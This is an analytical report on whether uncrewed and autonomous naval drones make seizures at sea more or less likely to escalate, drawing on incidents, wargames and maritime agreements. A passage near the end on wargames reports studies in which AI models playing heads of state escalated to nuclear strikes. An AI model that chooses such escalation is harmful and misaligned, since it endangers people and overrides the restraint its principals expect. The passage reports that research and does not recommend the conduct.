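In *The Remote Revolution*, Lin-Greenberg (2025) argues from a wider range of evidence that drone operations are less likely to grow into broader conflicts than similar crewed operations. He drew on archives and historical cases as well as games and surveys, according to MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*. One of his examples is the Soviet Union's capture of the American pilot Gary Powers after shooting down his aircraft in 1960. This wrecked a summit between Eisenhower and Khrushchev, which Lin-Greenberg thinks would very likely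 have gone ahead if the aircraft had been a drone. That is plausible, since both governments could have kept quiet, but nobody can test it.

He argues that drones add "new rungs on the escalation ladder", giving states more ways to confront each other without fighting a war, but he does not claim that drones prevent war. At a Boston University event described in the Pardee School's *The Remote Revolution*, he said that moral hazard leads to more frequent but generally less intense conflicts.

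### Aircraft lost in 2015, 2019 and 2023

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the loss. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet. Russia then bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The two incidents allow an unusually close comparison of uncrewed and crewed losses because they involved the same countries and happened only weeks apart. But the jet was also the second Russian aircraft Turkey had shot down in two months, which may have added to Russia's anger.

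On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down an RQ-4A Global Hawk, a large US Navy surveillance drone that cost about $130 million. Relations were already tense because President Trump had withdrawn from the nuclear agreement with Iran. The United States prepared to strike three Iranian sites, but Trump called off the attack. He wrote on Twitter that he stopped it ten minutes beforehand because a general had told him that 150 people would die, which he considered disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned drone. "We had nobody in the drone," he said, adding that a crew would have made "a big, big difference". The United States retaliated with a cyberattack instead.

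The World (2022) concludes that the lack of a crew kept the incident from starting a broader war. Trump's explanation supports that view, but by his account American forces were still minutes away from killing about 150 people over the loss of a drone. None of Lin-Greenberg's drone teams went nearly that far. The case is good evidence that the absence of casualties can change a leader's mind, but it does little to show that a government won't consider serious force in the first place.

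The next case involved a cheaper aircraft and a more powerful opponent. On 14 March 2023 two Russian fighters intercepted an American MQ-9 Reaper drone in international airspace over the Black Sea and broke its propeller, and the drone crashed. The United States did not retaliate with force. Jonathan Panter, a political scientist and former US Navy officer, wrote for CIMSEC soon afterwards that the Russians probably understood that American retaliation was unlikely. If he is right, the case supports both expectations, since the United States held back and the Russians may have acted because they expected it to.

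Panter contrasts the Reaper with a British RC-135, a crewed surveillance aircraft that Russian aircraft nearly shot down in late 2022. Defence officials later indicated that the consequences could have been severe. But the RC-135 returned, so nobody knows how Britain would have responded to its loss.

States have also shown restraint when their people were killed or captured. In 1969 North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft and killed all 31 people aboard. The United States sent a large force to the region but did not strike. In January 2016 Iran seized two US Navy patrol boats and their ten sailors near Farsi Island, in the Gulf, and released them the next day. A drone incident that ends peacefully might therefore have ended peacefully even if the craft had carried a crew.

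### Why a government might respond anyway

One reason a state might escalate over a lost uncrewed craft is that it contains secret technology. Three of the four drone teams in the wargames thought that Katunia could learn something sensitive from the wreckage, but most players considered the Predator too ordinary to justify a raid. One officer said that for an "extremely sensitive aircraft" the United States could send special forces or carry out a strike, despite the high risk of escalation. CNA's *Impact of Unmanned Systems to Escalation Dynamics*, a summary from an American research organisation that advises the military, makes the same exception. The Pentagon therefore has a practical reason to describe lost craft as old or commercially available, as it did in September 2026, because a government that says it has lost nothing important is under less pressure to get it back.

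Captured data can matter more than the hardware. A record of where a UUV has been searching may suggest where its owner's submarines operate. Panter also notes that most uncrewed vessels under development will work in networks with other vessels. If breaking into one gave an enemy access to the rest, the owner would have to treat the loss as a threat to its fleet. Fear for its own fleet could also motivate the captor. Small underwater craft with sonar could help find the submarines that carry a country's nuclear missiles, and a government that believed its submarines were at risk would have a strong reason to remove such craft, even if each one was cheap and lightly equipped.

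A captor that publicizes a seizure for prestige can make a quiet settlement harder. Press TV's *‘Intelligence superiority’* (2026) reported the capture of the Corsair under a boastful headline. Lin-Greenberg observes that a government can hide the loss of a drone more easily than the death or capture of a crew, and that silence is one way to avoid retaliating. Once the captor publishes a photograph of the hull, the owner can no longer hide the loss, and any decision not to respond will be public.

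Governments also worry about setting a precedent. A player on one of the drone teams warned that the "adversary will take advantage if we don't do anything". After Iran took the Saildrones in 2022, Farzin Nadimi argued in a Washington Institute article that failing to protect such craft would endanger American credibility. The concern is reasonable, because Iran may have learned from China's seizure in 2016. But a state can contest a precedent by protesting publicly, which preserves its legal claim, and the drone teams found several ways to show resolve short of a strike.

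### Many small risks

The number of incidents can matter as much as the danger of each one. If each incident independently has the same chance *p* of leading to escalation, the chance that at least one of *n* incidents escalates is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The figures in this table are invented to show how the arithmetic works.

| Invented case | Chance of escalation in each incident | Chance that at least one escalates |
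|---|---|---|
| 2 crewed seizures | 10% | 19% |
| 21 uncrewed seizures | 1% | 19% |
| 30 uncrewed seizures | 1% | 26% |
| 30 uncrewed seizures | 0.5% | 14% |
| 30 uncrewed seizures, tension rising halfway | 1% for the first 15, then 2% | 36% |

With two crewed seizures, the chance that neither escalates is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent, which leaves a 19 per cent chance that at least one does. Each uncrewed seizure in the third row is one-tenth as likely to escalate as a crewed one, but thirty of them carry a higher total risk than the two crewed seizures. The risks are equal at about 21 uncrewed seizures.

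This result depends on the invented numbers. If the risk of each uncrewed seizure were halved, the thirty together would be less likely to lead to escalation than the two crewed ones. The risk might also change over time. It could fall if two navies develop a routine for returning each other's craft, or rise if the owner loses patience. Escalations also differ in severity, and one that starts with a lost drone may be easier to stop than one that starts with a death.

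The CNAS survey allows a rough comparison of the escalation risk from encounters with drones and with crewed aircraft. Multiplying the 72 per cent of Americans who would shoot down a drone by the 23 per cent who would escalate after losing one gives about 17 per cent. For crewed aircraft, 45 per cent times 64 per cent gives about 29 per cent. Neither product is a forecast, because approval in a survey is not the probability that a government will act. But the comparison suggests that, in a single encounter, the lower willingness to escalate over a lost drone outweighs the greater willingness to shoot one down, and that two encounters with drones for every one with a crewed aircraft would be enough to cancel this benefit.

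Whether drones reduce the overall danger therefore depends on whether they replace crewed craft or add to them. Lin-Greenberg's theory is about replacement, but navies also buy uncrewed vessels to watch places where they would not have sent a warship. In 2022, the US Navy intended to have as many as 100 drone boats in its Middle East region by the following summer, according to The Washington Institute. A Saildrone that takes over a dangerous patrol from sailors probably lowers the risk of escalation, but one sent to an area that nobody patrolled before creates a new opportunity for a seizure.

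### Could legal uncertainty make escalation more likely?

Laurel Baker's *Caught in the Undertow* (December 2025) argues that disputes over the law may make escalation harder to predict. The paper is about the "gray zone", meaning hostile acts between states that stop short of armed conflict. Baker wrote it as a research associate at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government laboratory.

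She argues that uncrewed craft are well suited to such acts because they are cheap, versatile and hard to spot. The law is unclear about how to classify these craft and who is responsible for them, so a state can use them aggressively with few legal consequences. The victim has few legal remedies, which may push it towards more forceful ones. The aggressor has to guess how much the victim will tolerate. Each incident may be minor, but the victim may respond to the accumulated total, and the aggressor may not know in advance which act will trigger that response.

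The argument applies to seizing drones as well as to using them. Baker thinks an uncrewed craft may command less respect than a crewed ship, even if it has the same legal rights, and so may be more likely to be quickly detained or destroyed. She adds that a malicious owner could exploit this by using one as bait.

Baker's evidence is a qualitative review of dozens of academic works, web pages and press reports. She did not run an experiment or count incidents, and she used her own judgement to rate how escalatory different acts would be in her tables. She presents the link between legal friction and escalation as a hypothesis and says that she is not a lawyer. She concludes that it is "not fully clear" whether uncrewed craft will calm or aggravate such confrontations overall.

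Her main real-world example is China's harassment of its neighbours' vessels in the South China Sea, which shows that a state may keep pushing where the law is disputed and enforcement is weak. But the vessels she describes are mostly crewed, and the neighbours have mainly answered with legal appeals and limited responses. The example therefore supports her point about persistent pressure better than her point about sudden escalation. Some of her ratings also point towards restraint. She suggests that states may tolerate surveillance by uncrewed craft as ordinary statecraft, and expects that stealing data or technology from one would probably not cause escalation by itself.

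CNA describes a similar danger, in which forces cross a threshold by accident because the two sides have no shared rules for uncrewed craft. It cites the 2016 glider, which China and the United States labeled in incompatible ways. But the uncertainty may have helped them settle that incident quickly, because China could return the glider as a found object without admitting that it had seized a naval vessel. If both governments had agreed that the glider was a warship, the Chinese crew might have left it alone, but a seizure would have been much harder to pass off as a misunderstanding. Clearer law would probably prevent some incidents and make others more serious.

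### From the air to the sea

All the experiments described here involved aircraft. The work on vessels is mostly conceptual or based on reviews of past operations. Dunley (2024), in *Small Mobile Pieces of National Sovereignty?*, argues that uncrewed vessels differ from crewed ones in ways that affect diplomacy, political signalling and escalation, and that navies are still working out how to regard them. CNA's review covered the maritime domain and found effects in both directions. For example, when no lives are at stake, a navy may take less care over a confrontation, or it may be more patient. Even for aircraft, *Unmanned Aerial Systems' Influences on Conflict Escalation Dynamics*, a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the effects on escalation as "not well—or consistently—understood".

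The finding that leaders and officers care more about people than about machines probably also holds at sea, since there is no obvious reason why it would not. A navy that loses a Saildrone should feel less anger, and face less public pressure, than one that loses a patrol boat and its crew.

A seizure at sea may be easier to settle than a shooting in the air because the captor can return the vessel. It can hold the vessel for hours or months, during which diplomats can bargain for its release. Iran released the Saildrones it seized, which it could not have done with the Global Hawk it shot down, and an owner that gets its craft back has less reason to retaliate. However, the captor can use that time to copy data or remove equipment, so returning the vessel may not fully repair the loss.

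A slow seizure also gives the owner a chance to intervene. Lin-Greenberg's players decided how to respond to a loss that had already happened. A commander who sees a drone under tow has to decide whether to prevent the loss, and there are people aboard the towing boat. The wartime shooting of September 2026, after which Iran reported fishermen missing, is little evidence of how often navies would shoot in peacetime, but it suggests that a dispute over an uncrewed craft can still lead to deaths. Deaths on the captor's side could provoke the anger that the loss of a drone does not.

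The owner may also have trouble finding out what happened. An aerial drone that survives an attempted hack usually returns to base within hours, where technicians can examine it, but a vessel may be at sea for months. According to Panter, if the vessel stops transmitting, its owner may struggle to tell a breakdown from an attack, and in a crisis might suspect that a wider attack has begun.

Finally, a vessel that looks empty may have people aboard. Panter expects a transition that may last decades, in which many vessels can sail with or without a crew. An attacker who rams a vessel he believes is empty could kill a few technicians below deck. The owner would then have to decide whether to believe that the attacker did not know they were there.

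## What does greater autonomy add to the danger?

Autonomy makes a seizure more dangerous mainly when software controls how a craft reacts to people who come near it. In the cases known by December 2026, software mostly handled navigation, and people decided when to shoot. Navies have military reasons to let software make more of those decisions.

### How far navies have got

On 8 October 2026 the aircraft carrier USS *Theodore Roosevelt* left San Diego for the Pacific, and an uncrewed ship, *Seahawk*, sailed with its strike group. According to The Maritime Executive's *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time* (2026), no deployed carrier group had previously sailed with an uncrewed vessel too large to stow on another ship. Acting Navy Secretary Hung Cao announced the deployment at an Army conference (Vincent, *US Navy deploys unmanned maritime drone to support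 carrier strike group*, 2026).

The US Navy has ordered many more vessels of this size. *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs* (Ceder, 2026) reports that on 29 September it announced contracts with three companies for 30 medium USVs at around $40 million each, or about $1.2 billion in total. The order shows that the Navy wants these vessels, but they may not be at sea soon, because it has persistently struggled to field larger USVs, as *Navy Orders 30 Drone Ships* (Trevithick, 2026) notes.

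Baker ranks China second to the United States in developing and deploying uncrewed vessels. In 2025 China unveiled the AJX002, an extra-large UUV for laying mines. Shanghai University's Jinghai survey boats, which have civilian and military uses, reportedly work in remote waters as well as near China's coast. Chinese craft have also navigated autonomously for up to thousands of kilometres.

In September 2026 Ukraine's navy released footage of what it believes was the first fight between two drone boats. A Ukrainian Sargan-3000 fired short bursts from a 12.7-millimetre machine gun at a Russian boat in the Black Sea, hitting its hull, mast and antennas until it sank. The Maritime Executive's *Ukraine Wins "World's First" Unmanned-Vessel Naval Battle* reports that the Russian boat was a one-way attack boat and appeared to have no defensive weapons. A person controlled the Ukrainian gun remotely,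 so the fight is not evidence that software can or should choose when to fire.

The public evidence is strongest for navigation and weaker for the claim that a large vessel can operate for long periods without maintenance or a crew. When Leidos, which built *Seahawk*, delivered it in 2021, a company executive said its systems could run for months without either, but this was the seller's description of its own design. *Seahawk* was then unarmed and carried surveillance equipment and a sonar for tracking submarines. The Navy has not released its present configuration. Cao invited his audience to "imagine having more guns out there", which hints at weapons but does not establish that *Seahawk* has any.

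Software that selects targets is much older than uncrewed vessels. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), by the retired US submarine officer Thomas Shugart, says armed forces have used semi-autonomous weapons for decades, including air defence systems, torpedoes and a mine that releases a torpedo at submarines. Shugart expects the United States and China to attack each other's communications in any war, which would make a craft that needs constant instructions nearly useless. Both countries therefore have a strong reason to let software make more of the decisions.

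### Which dangers come from the software?

One way to separate the effects of autonomy from those of having no crew is to imagine a person ashore steering the same boat over a perfectly reliable link. Any danger that remains in that case does not come from the software.

| Danger in a seizure | With a reliable remote operator | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody answers a hail | Mostly disappears, if the boat can relay a radio call | No crew, made worse by autonomy |
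| Breakdown, interference and intent look alike | Shrinks, because the operator can explain some behaviour | Both |
| The hull may hold cameras or explosives | Remains | No crew |
| The craft evades or resists without an order | Disappears | Software |
| Several craft react within seconds | Shrinks, because people need time to decide | Software |
| The captor learns how similar craft will behave | Shrinks, because people make more of the decisions | Software |

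Communication links can fail, and a craft underwater may have no link at all. A craft that is normally operated remotely may therefore depend on its software during a confrontation.

### Nobody answers the radio

When a patrol ship meets an unfamiliar crewed boat near a naval base, the officer in charge can ask its captain where he is going and why. An uncrewed boat may not be able to communicate on the usual frequencies, as *Uncrewed but Confident* (Shugart, 2024) points out. *The Legality of Electromagnetic Interference with Maritime Autonomous Vehicles* (Reynolds and Nasu, 2025) describes a commander who has no ship's master to contact and no physical space to board. Taking the boat in tow may then seem the only way to find out what it is doing.

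A drone boat can carry a transponder that broadcasts its name, course and speed through the Automatic Identification System, as crewed ships commonly do. This can help others identify the boat, but they can't tell from the signal why it has been circling a naval base for hours.

If the patrol ship can reach a remote operator, that person could explain the vessel's behavior. But CNA warns that such operators may work outside the region and know less about the orders that apply there, and that their superiors may supervise them less closely because no sailors are at risk. An operator who gives the patrol ship a wrong answer could do more harm than one who gives no answer.

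An autonomous vessel can also misread signals from people. RAND, an American research organisation, expects machines to be worse than people at interpreting the signals that humans use to deter each other, especially those meant to calm a situation. A patrol ship might slow down and point its guns away to show that it intends no harm, but software designed to avoid collisions might register only that there is a vessel 300 metres away.

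When drones were seized in 2016 and in the Red Sea in 2022, American ships were close enough to talk to the captors by radio. A drone that patrols alone may have no ship close enough to do this, and the peacetime cases don't show what happens when nobody can contact the captors.

### Breakdown, interference or intent?

If a UUV surfaces three miles off a foreign naval base, a current may have carried it there, its software may have miscalculated its position, somebody may have interfered with its navigation, or its owner may have sent it to spy. The coastal state cannot tell which of these happened from the vehicle's presence alone.

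When a Soviet submarine ran aground near a Swedish base in 1981, the Swedes could question its captain. With a UUV, the best evidence of the voyage is the craft's own log, which the coastal state can read only by opening a craft that the owner may consider immune from search. The inspection could clear the owner of spying, but it might also start a second dispute.

The state that owns the UUV would probably blame a malfunction whether or not there had been one, so its explanation alone should hardly change the coastal state's estimate of whether the intrusion was deliberate. Repeated incidents are better evidence. An accident may well explain one UUV near a submarine base, but probably not a fourth in the same place within a year.

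Greater autonomy makes it more likely that a vessel will do something that was neither an accident nor ordered. Panter observes that the more independently a vessel operates, the easier it is to attribute its behaviour to its programming, but the harder it is to know whether anyone intended a particular act. For example, a navy might program a boat to keep watching any foreign warship it meets. If the warship goes home, the boat might follow it into its home state's territorial sea. The software would have worked correctly, although nobody had chosen to enter foreign waters at that time. The owner could honestly deny ordering the intrusion, and the coastal state could reasonably say that the owner caused it.

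Interference makes the cause of an incident harder to establish. Reynolds and Nasu argue that a warship may in some circumstances briefly block communication between an uncrewed craft and its operator if the craft is manoeuvring dangerously. That may be safer than shooting at it. But while the link is down, the operator cannot steer, so a remotely operated craft becomes autonomous and follows its programmed instructions when it is already in a dangerous situation. The operator sees only a lost signal, which could also mean that a component has failed.

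It is also unclear whether the Corsair captured in December 2026 broke down or was hacked. Iran says it hacked the boat, but The Maritime Executive calls that unlikely. In peacetime the cause of such a loss could matter a great deal. A government would treat a breakdown as an engineering problem, but if it believed a rival had taken control of one boat, it would have to worry about every boat of that type.

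### Cameras or explosives?

Baker considers swappable payloads one of the main attractions of uncrewed vessels, but they also mean that a captor may not be able to tell what a vessel is for by looking at it. The Corsair, for example, has served as both a rescue boat and a bomb. CNAS thinks that observers can see whether some uncrewed craft carry weapons, but a gun on deck is much easier to see than explosives inside a closed hull. Baker also reports that some craft go from concept to testing within a year, so a navy's recognition guide may soon be out of date.

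A commander who wants to stop such a boat must either send sailors to board it or fire from a distance. If, to take an invented figure, one boat in a hundred carries explosives that go off when somebody boards, a navy that boards twenty boats has an 18 per cent chance of at least one explosion. The commander may decide to fire rather than accept that risk to spare a foreign government's cameras.

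Sinking uncrewed craft instead of seizing them would make peacetime incidents harder to settle, because a sunken craft cannot be returned. Romania's destruction of a drifting Sea Baby in 2025 is some evidence that navies already prefer to sink them, though the Sea Baby is a known type of attack boat, so the Romanians did not have to guess whether it was dangerous.

Autonomous software adds little to this danger, since an operator could steer the same explosives by radio. The lack of a crew adds more, because few navies would put sailors aboard a boat designed to blow up, and a captor who sees people on deck therefore has some reason to think the boat isn't a weapon of that kind.

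### Craft that protect themselves

A navy could program its uncrewed craft to respond when someone tries to seize them. Erasing the memory would hurt nobody, but driving away at full speed might hurt a sailor who had just attached a line or was climbing aboard. A Corsair can reach 35 knots, or about 18 metres a second. Flooding the hull could endanger a crew lifting the craft with a crane, and a gun or an explosive charge could kill.

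The person who programs an uncrewed boat to set off a charge when something touches its hull may have thieves in mind. Months later, the boat drifts into a shipping lane, a coastguard crew comes alongside, and the sensors detect the contact and trigger the charge. The owner's government then has to say either that the boat did what it was programmed to do, which sounds like admitting it set a trap, or that the boat malfunctioned, which the other side may not believe.

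The coastguard could not have known the rule in advance. CNAS notes that one state cannot readily verify these instructions in another's craft, such as whether it will use lethal force if someone approaches within a certain distance. It suggests that a rival navy might deliberately provoke an uncrewed system to learn how its owner has programmed it. Each test would bring people close to a machine whose response they could not predict, and the owner could mistake the test for an attempted seizure.

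This is still a warning about possible designs. Published accounts of the known seizures describe no craft that fought back or blew itself up to avoid capture. But autonomous systems have mistakenly engaged friendly or civilian targets, and RAND recommends studying those cases. A sensor that cannot reliably recognise a friendly aircraft is also unlikely to tell whether the people seizing a vessel are thieves or coastguards.

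### Seconds instead of hours

Iran towed a Saildrone for about four hours in August 2022. Faster craft would leave commanders less time to respond. If a boat travelling at 35 knots turned towards a warship from two nautical miles away, the captain would have less than three and a half minutes to identify it, warn it and decide whether to fire.

That pressure comes from the boat's speed, and a remotely operated boat could cause it too. Autonomy can also speed up reactions, because software doesn't have to wait for a person. Suppose one navy programs its drone boats to stay within 300 metres of any companion boat that a foreign ship takes in tow, to film it. The other navy programs its uncrewed escorts to fire warning shots at anything that comes within 500 metres. Each rule sounds moderate by itself, but together they would lead to gunfire at every tow, possibly before either commander knows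 the shooting has begun.

Autonomous boats are more likely to escalate a misreading when they operate in a group, since several may respond to one event and then to each other. Human crews can also misread each other, but one of them may hesitate or call headquarters, which gives somebody a chance to notice the mistake. Programmers can write a delay into the software, although a navy that fears a surprise attack will not want one.

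CNAS worries most about fights between fleets armed with missiles, in which the side that strikes first has a large advantage. If either side thought an attack had begun, it would have little time to investigate. The danger is therefore serious when a group of armed boats is near a carrier during a crisis over Taiwan. A glider poses little of this danger because it is too slow and harmless to require a response within seconds.

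No public case yet shows two autonomous groups escalating against each other. The Black Sea fight involved one boat on each side, and the Russian boat did not shoot back. The Maritime Executive suggests that flotillas of small gunboats could one day hunt explosive boats. An operator might struggle to aim at many fast targets at once, so designers would have good reason to automate the guns.

### What a captor can learn from the software

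If a captor could work out when one drone boat turns away, calls for help or opens fire, it would have a good idea of what others with the same software would do. Capturing a crewed patrol boat can reveal much about its equipment and orders, but less about how other captains will behave, because captains differ from one another much more than copies of the same program do.

This gives the captor a reason to take the craft and the owner a reason to get it back quickly. It also makes a quick return less satisfactory than it would be for a glider, because the owner of an autonomous boat may have to assume that the other side has copied the boat's instructions.

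The owner can limit the damage by changing the software on its remaining craft, much as navies change their codes after a loss. Baker expects manufacturers to aim for simpler designs, partly so that there is less technology to steal. There is no public evidence that any captor has extracted useful decision-making software from a seized vessel.

The growing size of the vessels may matter as much as their software. One of the new medium USVs costs $40 million, about as much as 16 Dive-LDs or more than 260 gliders like the one China took in 2016. Navies could call the smaller craft expendable with some conviction, but would find that harder with a ship this expensive, particularly one that had been sailing with a carrier.

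### What wargames have found

In work led by Yuna Wong for the 2020 report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, RAND used a wargame to study autonomy and deterrence. Human players handled a conflict in which their forces included autonomous systems, and they could choose how much autonomy to give those systems.

In a RAND wargame, the speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Players also changed the systems' autonomy settings to show resolve, much as a government might move troops to a border. RAND concluded that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, but it found that replacing crewed forces with uncrewed ones might not look like a weaker commitment to an ally.

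The use of autonomy settings as signals is the finding most relevant to seizures. CNAS says that outsiders cannot readily verify whether a craft is autonomous or under remote control. A navy that wanted to warn others off by switching its boats to autonomous operation would therefore have to announce the change and be believed. Panter explains that the other side might doubt the announcement because a state could claim that nobody can recall its boats, to make the other side give way, while secretly keeping a means of recalling them. If the other side wrongly suspected a bluff and did not give way, nobody would be able to stop the boats.

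RAND calls its study exploratory. A single game shows that fast systems can cause unintended escalation, but not how often they would or whether the same players would also have escalated with slower forces.

Later games had mixed results. For the 2024 CNAS report, Shugart worked with Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford University's Hoover Institution on a tabletop exercise set six years in the future. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* describes a scenario in which the United States sent a carrier group to support the Philippines against Chinese incursions in the South China Sea, and both sides deployed large numbers of uncrewed aircraft, surface vessels and small submarines. The exercise, meant to test safety rules for such craft, suggested that governments might set the rules aside in a severe crisis because uncrewed craft let them confront the other side at lower stakes.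 Shugart calls this a "half-rung" on the escalation ladder. On this account, a government might tolerate or even choose the loss of a drone to avoid something worse.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) ran crisis games in early 2023 as a randomised trial. Players faced a rival great power and were uncertain how far it had integrated artificial intelligence. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports that different levels of the technology had no observable effect on the players' strategy, which was generally to try to combine several kinds of response. This is evidence against the idea that a rival's use of artificial intelligence will by itself make leaders reckless. It is less informative about a boat that reacts before any leader hears of the incident.

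*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a newer experiment that replaced the human players with AI models and gave two imaginary nuclear-armed states a border dispute. In the first two versions, the models set their own aims and avoided war, even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. In the third, that side also had an explicit objective to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the game ended in nuclear strikes. Kenneth Payne had earlier found tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of simulations.

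League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they cannot tell whether the objective or some other feature of the game explains the difference from Payne's result. Their models also played heads of state, not patrol boats. Still, the result suggests that the objective programmed into a naval craft could matter in practice. "Do not let anyone take this vessel" and "avoid harming anyone who approaches" are both plausible instructions, but they could lead to very different behaviour when a fishing boat comes alongside.

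None of these games tested the seizure of a single vessel in peacetime. The Forge, a site run by Australia's defence department, similarly criticises CNA's work on escalation as largely conceptual and short of real cases. Panter wrote in 2023 that uncrewed vessels had little or no operational record to draw conclusions from. The wars in the Gulf and the Black Sea have since provided a record of combat, but it cannot show how autonomous craft would affect two states trying to avoid war.

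### The case for letting software decide

Software could also make a seizure less dangerous. A sailor who sees armed men approaching may shoot out of fear for his life. A machine has no life to protect, so its owner can program it to hold fire even if someone fires first, and would at worst lose a boat. CNAS mentions the argument that autonomous systems could make less emotional decisions, and adds that better navigation software might reduce human error, the most common cause of collisions at sea.

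Uncrewed craft can also keep people out of an adversary's reach. In 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft. The fighter's pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island of Hainan, where China detained them. An uncrewed surveillance aircraft would have given China no crew to detain, though the Chinese pilot would still have been in danger. More recently, during the war in the Gulf, the US Navy used UUVs to clear mines from the Strait of Hormuz without exposing the crews of its minehunting ships to Iranian attack, according to Cao.

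This benefit mostly comes from having nobody aboard, so a remotely operated boat would provide it too. The argument for software itself is that it can follow the same cautious rule at any hour, even after a week of harassment that might anger a human operator. But if its sensors misread the situation, it will follow the wrong rule just as consistently, and so may every other boat that runs the same program.

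An autonomous craft's cameras, position logs and record of its software's decisions could also show whether a patrol boat rammed the craft or the craft turned into the boat's path. But the owner decides what to publish, and whoever seizes the craft may take the only complete copy of these records. No published footage has settled who was aboard the boats that American forces destroyed around a Saildrone in September 2026.

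If other navies know that a boat is programmed never to resist, they may seize it more often because the risk is low. If they think it might resist, they may leave it alone or sink it from a distance. For a cheap, unarmed survey craft, the passive setting seems clearly better, because losing the boat would be far less serious than killing someone on the other side. Navies will find the choice harder with a medium USV that carries missiles, because a captor would also get the weapons.

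## Which rules or practices could make these incidents less dangerous?

Navies already have several agreements for avoiding accidents with each other, but negotiators designed them for crewed ships. Most proposals for uncrewed craft would extend or copy these agreements. The seizures of 2016 and 2022 offer a rough test of what each measure could achieve, though they reveal little about armed or highly autonomous boats. The measures are all for peacetime, since an enemy may capture a drone in war however clearly its owner has marked it.

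### What navies have already agreed

| Arrangement | Who takes part | Force | Does it reach uncrewed vessels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | United States and Russia | Binding | Doubtful, because it defines a warship partly by its crew |
| US–China memorandum, 2014 | The two defence ministries | Political commitment | Apparently not |
| Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, 2014 | Western Pacific navies, and any other that wishes | Voluntary | It names uncrewed aircraft but not uncrewed vessels |
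| Code for autonomous ships, 2026 | States that choose to apply it | Voluntary until at least 2032 | Only commercial cargo ships |

The 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union restricts dangerous manoeuvres and harassment, and requires the two navies to meet regularly about incidents. According to a U.S. Navy instruction, Russia inherited the agreement, which applies beyond the territorial sea and covers American naval auxiliaries as well as warships. It would therefore protect a survey ship like the *Bowditch* from Russian harassment, but China and Iran are not parties. Shugart points out that the Russian pilots who brought down an American Reaper drone in 2023 would have violated the agreement if the Reaper had been crewed.

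Collisions between the American and Soviet navies became rarer and less severe after the two countries signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972, according to CNAS, although Soviet warships were still shouldering American ones in the 1980s. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, thinks the agreement reduced the risk of accidental conflict, "albeit mildly".

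China and the United States set up talks on maritime safety in 1998. Their defence ministries added rules for encounters at sea in 2014 and for encounters between aircraft in 2015. China had long refused such an agreement because it implied that the two countries were adversaries, as the Americans and Soviets had been. According to an article published by U.S. Pacific Command, China's position changed once both governments recognised that they could not reconcile their views of maritime law but still needed to avoid an accidental clash.

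The 2014 memorandum contains the rule that bears most directly on seizures. As Shugart summarises it, neither side should board or salvage the other's military vessels or aircraft without explicit prior consent. China broke the memorandum when it took the American glider two years later, if the memorandum covered the glider. But Shugart reads the memorandum's definitions as excluding uncrewed warships, and a two-metre glider may not be a vessel at all. The preamble, reproduced in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior* (2014), relies on the collision regulations, which also apply only to vessels.

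Another weakness of the talks is that China tends to treat military contacts as a reward for good American behaviour. The talks may therefore lapse when relations are bad, which is when they are most needed to handle a dispute over a seized drone.

A group of Western Pacific navies, including those of China and the United States, approved the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea in Qingdao, China, in April 2014. Under the code, commanders should keep a safe distance, make contact by radio, and avoid acts such as aiming guns or fire-control radar at the other ship. Iran does not belong to the group, but any navy may use the code. The English text appears in *洋上での不慮の遭遇をした場合の行動基準(CUES) v1.0* (2019), an unofficial Japanese translation.

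Shugart thinks this code excludes uncrewed warships too. But a drone's owner could argue that the drone is a naval auxiliary, which the code also protects. The code defines an auxiliary as a vessel, other than a warship, that armed forces own or exclusively control and use for government non-commercial service. The definition doesn't mention a crew. A Saildrone owned by the US Navy fits it fairly well, but one that a contractor owns and operates may not.

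Under the code, any interference with a naval ship infringes the sovereignty of its flag state. The Chinese navy had accepted the code less than three years before it took the glider. If the glider was a vessel, the seizure was contrary to the code, which would have strengthened the American protest but probably not prevented the seizure. The code mostly helps ships communicate, and the two sides were already in radio contact in both this incident and the one in the Red Sea in 2022.

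The newest arrangement is the least relevant to naval drones. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) announced that the organisation had adopted a safety code for autonomous surface ships in May, to take effect as a voluntary code on 1 July. The code applies to cargo ships under the main treaty on safety of life at sea, which generally exempts warships and cargo ships of less than 500 gross tons. It therefore does not cover the gliders, Saildrones and Corsair described so far. The IMO expects a binding version to enter into force in January 2032, about four years later than it was planning in early 2024.

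The code could still influence naval law indirectly. It makes the master responsible for the ship even when he is not aboard. If governments accept that for merchant ships, they will find it harder to argue that nobody can command a naval vessel from shore.

### Marks, registers and signals

The glider taken in 2016 already carried a notice of ownership, so a registration number would have added nothing. There is also no sign that the Iranian crews in 2022 were really unsure whose Saildrones they had taken. But better identification could have weakened the explanations given afterward, because a navy cannot easily call a craft unidentified if its hull number is in a public register.

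Marks would help more when a fisherman finds a craft far from its owner. If the glider found near Selayar had carried an identifying number, Indonesia could have telephoned its owner. But the owner had probably left it black and unmarked on purpose, and would have been unlikely to register it voluntarily. States could give owners a reason to mark their craft by agreeing that a finder may open and keep any unmarked one.

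In CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre prefer self-enforcing rules of this kind. Their examples come from war. For instance, an army that refuses to take prisoners gives its enemies a reason to fight to the end.

A register could list each craft's hull number, the responsible navy and a telephone number staffed day and night, without publishing the craft's location. This would still reveal roughly how many craft a navy has, which the navy may want to hide. Some civil registers already accommodate uncrewed ships. New Zealand, for example, lets owners apply for exemptions from crewing and watchkeeping rules so that they can register such ships, as Fletcher and colleagues explain.

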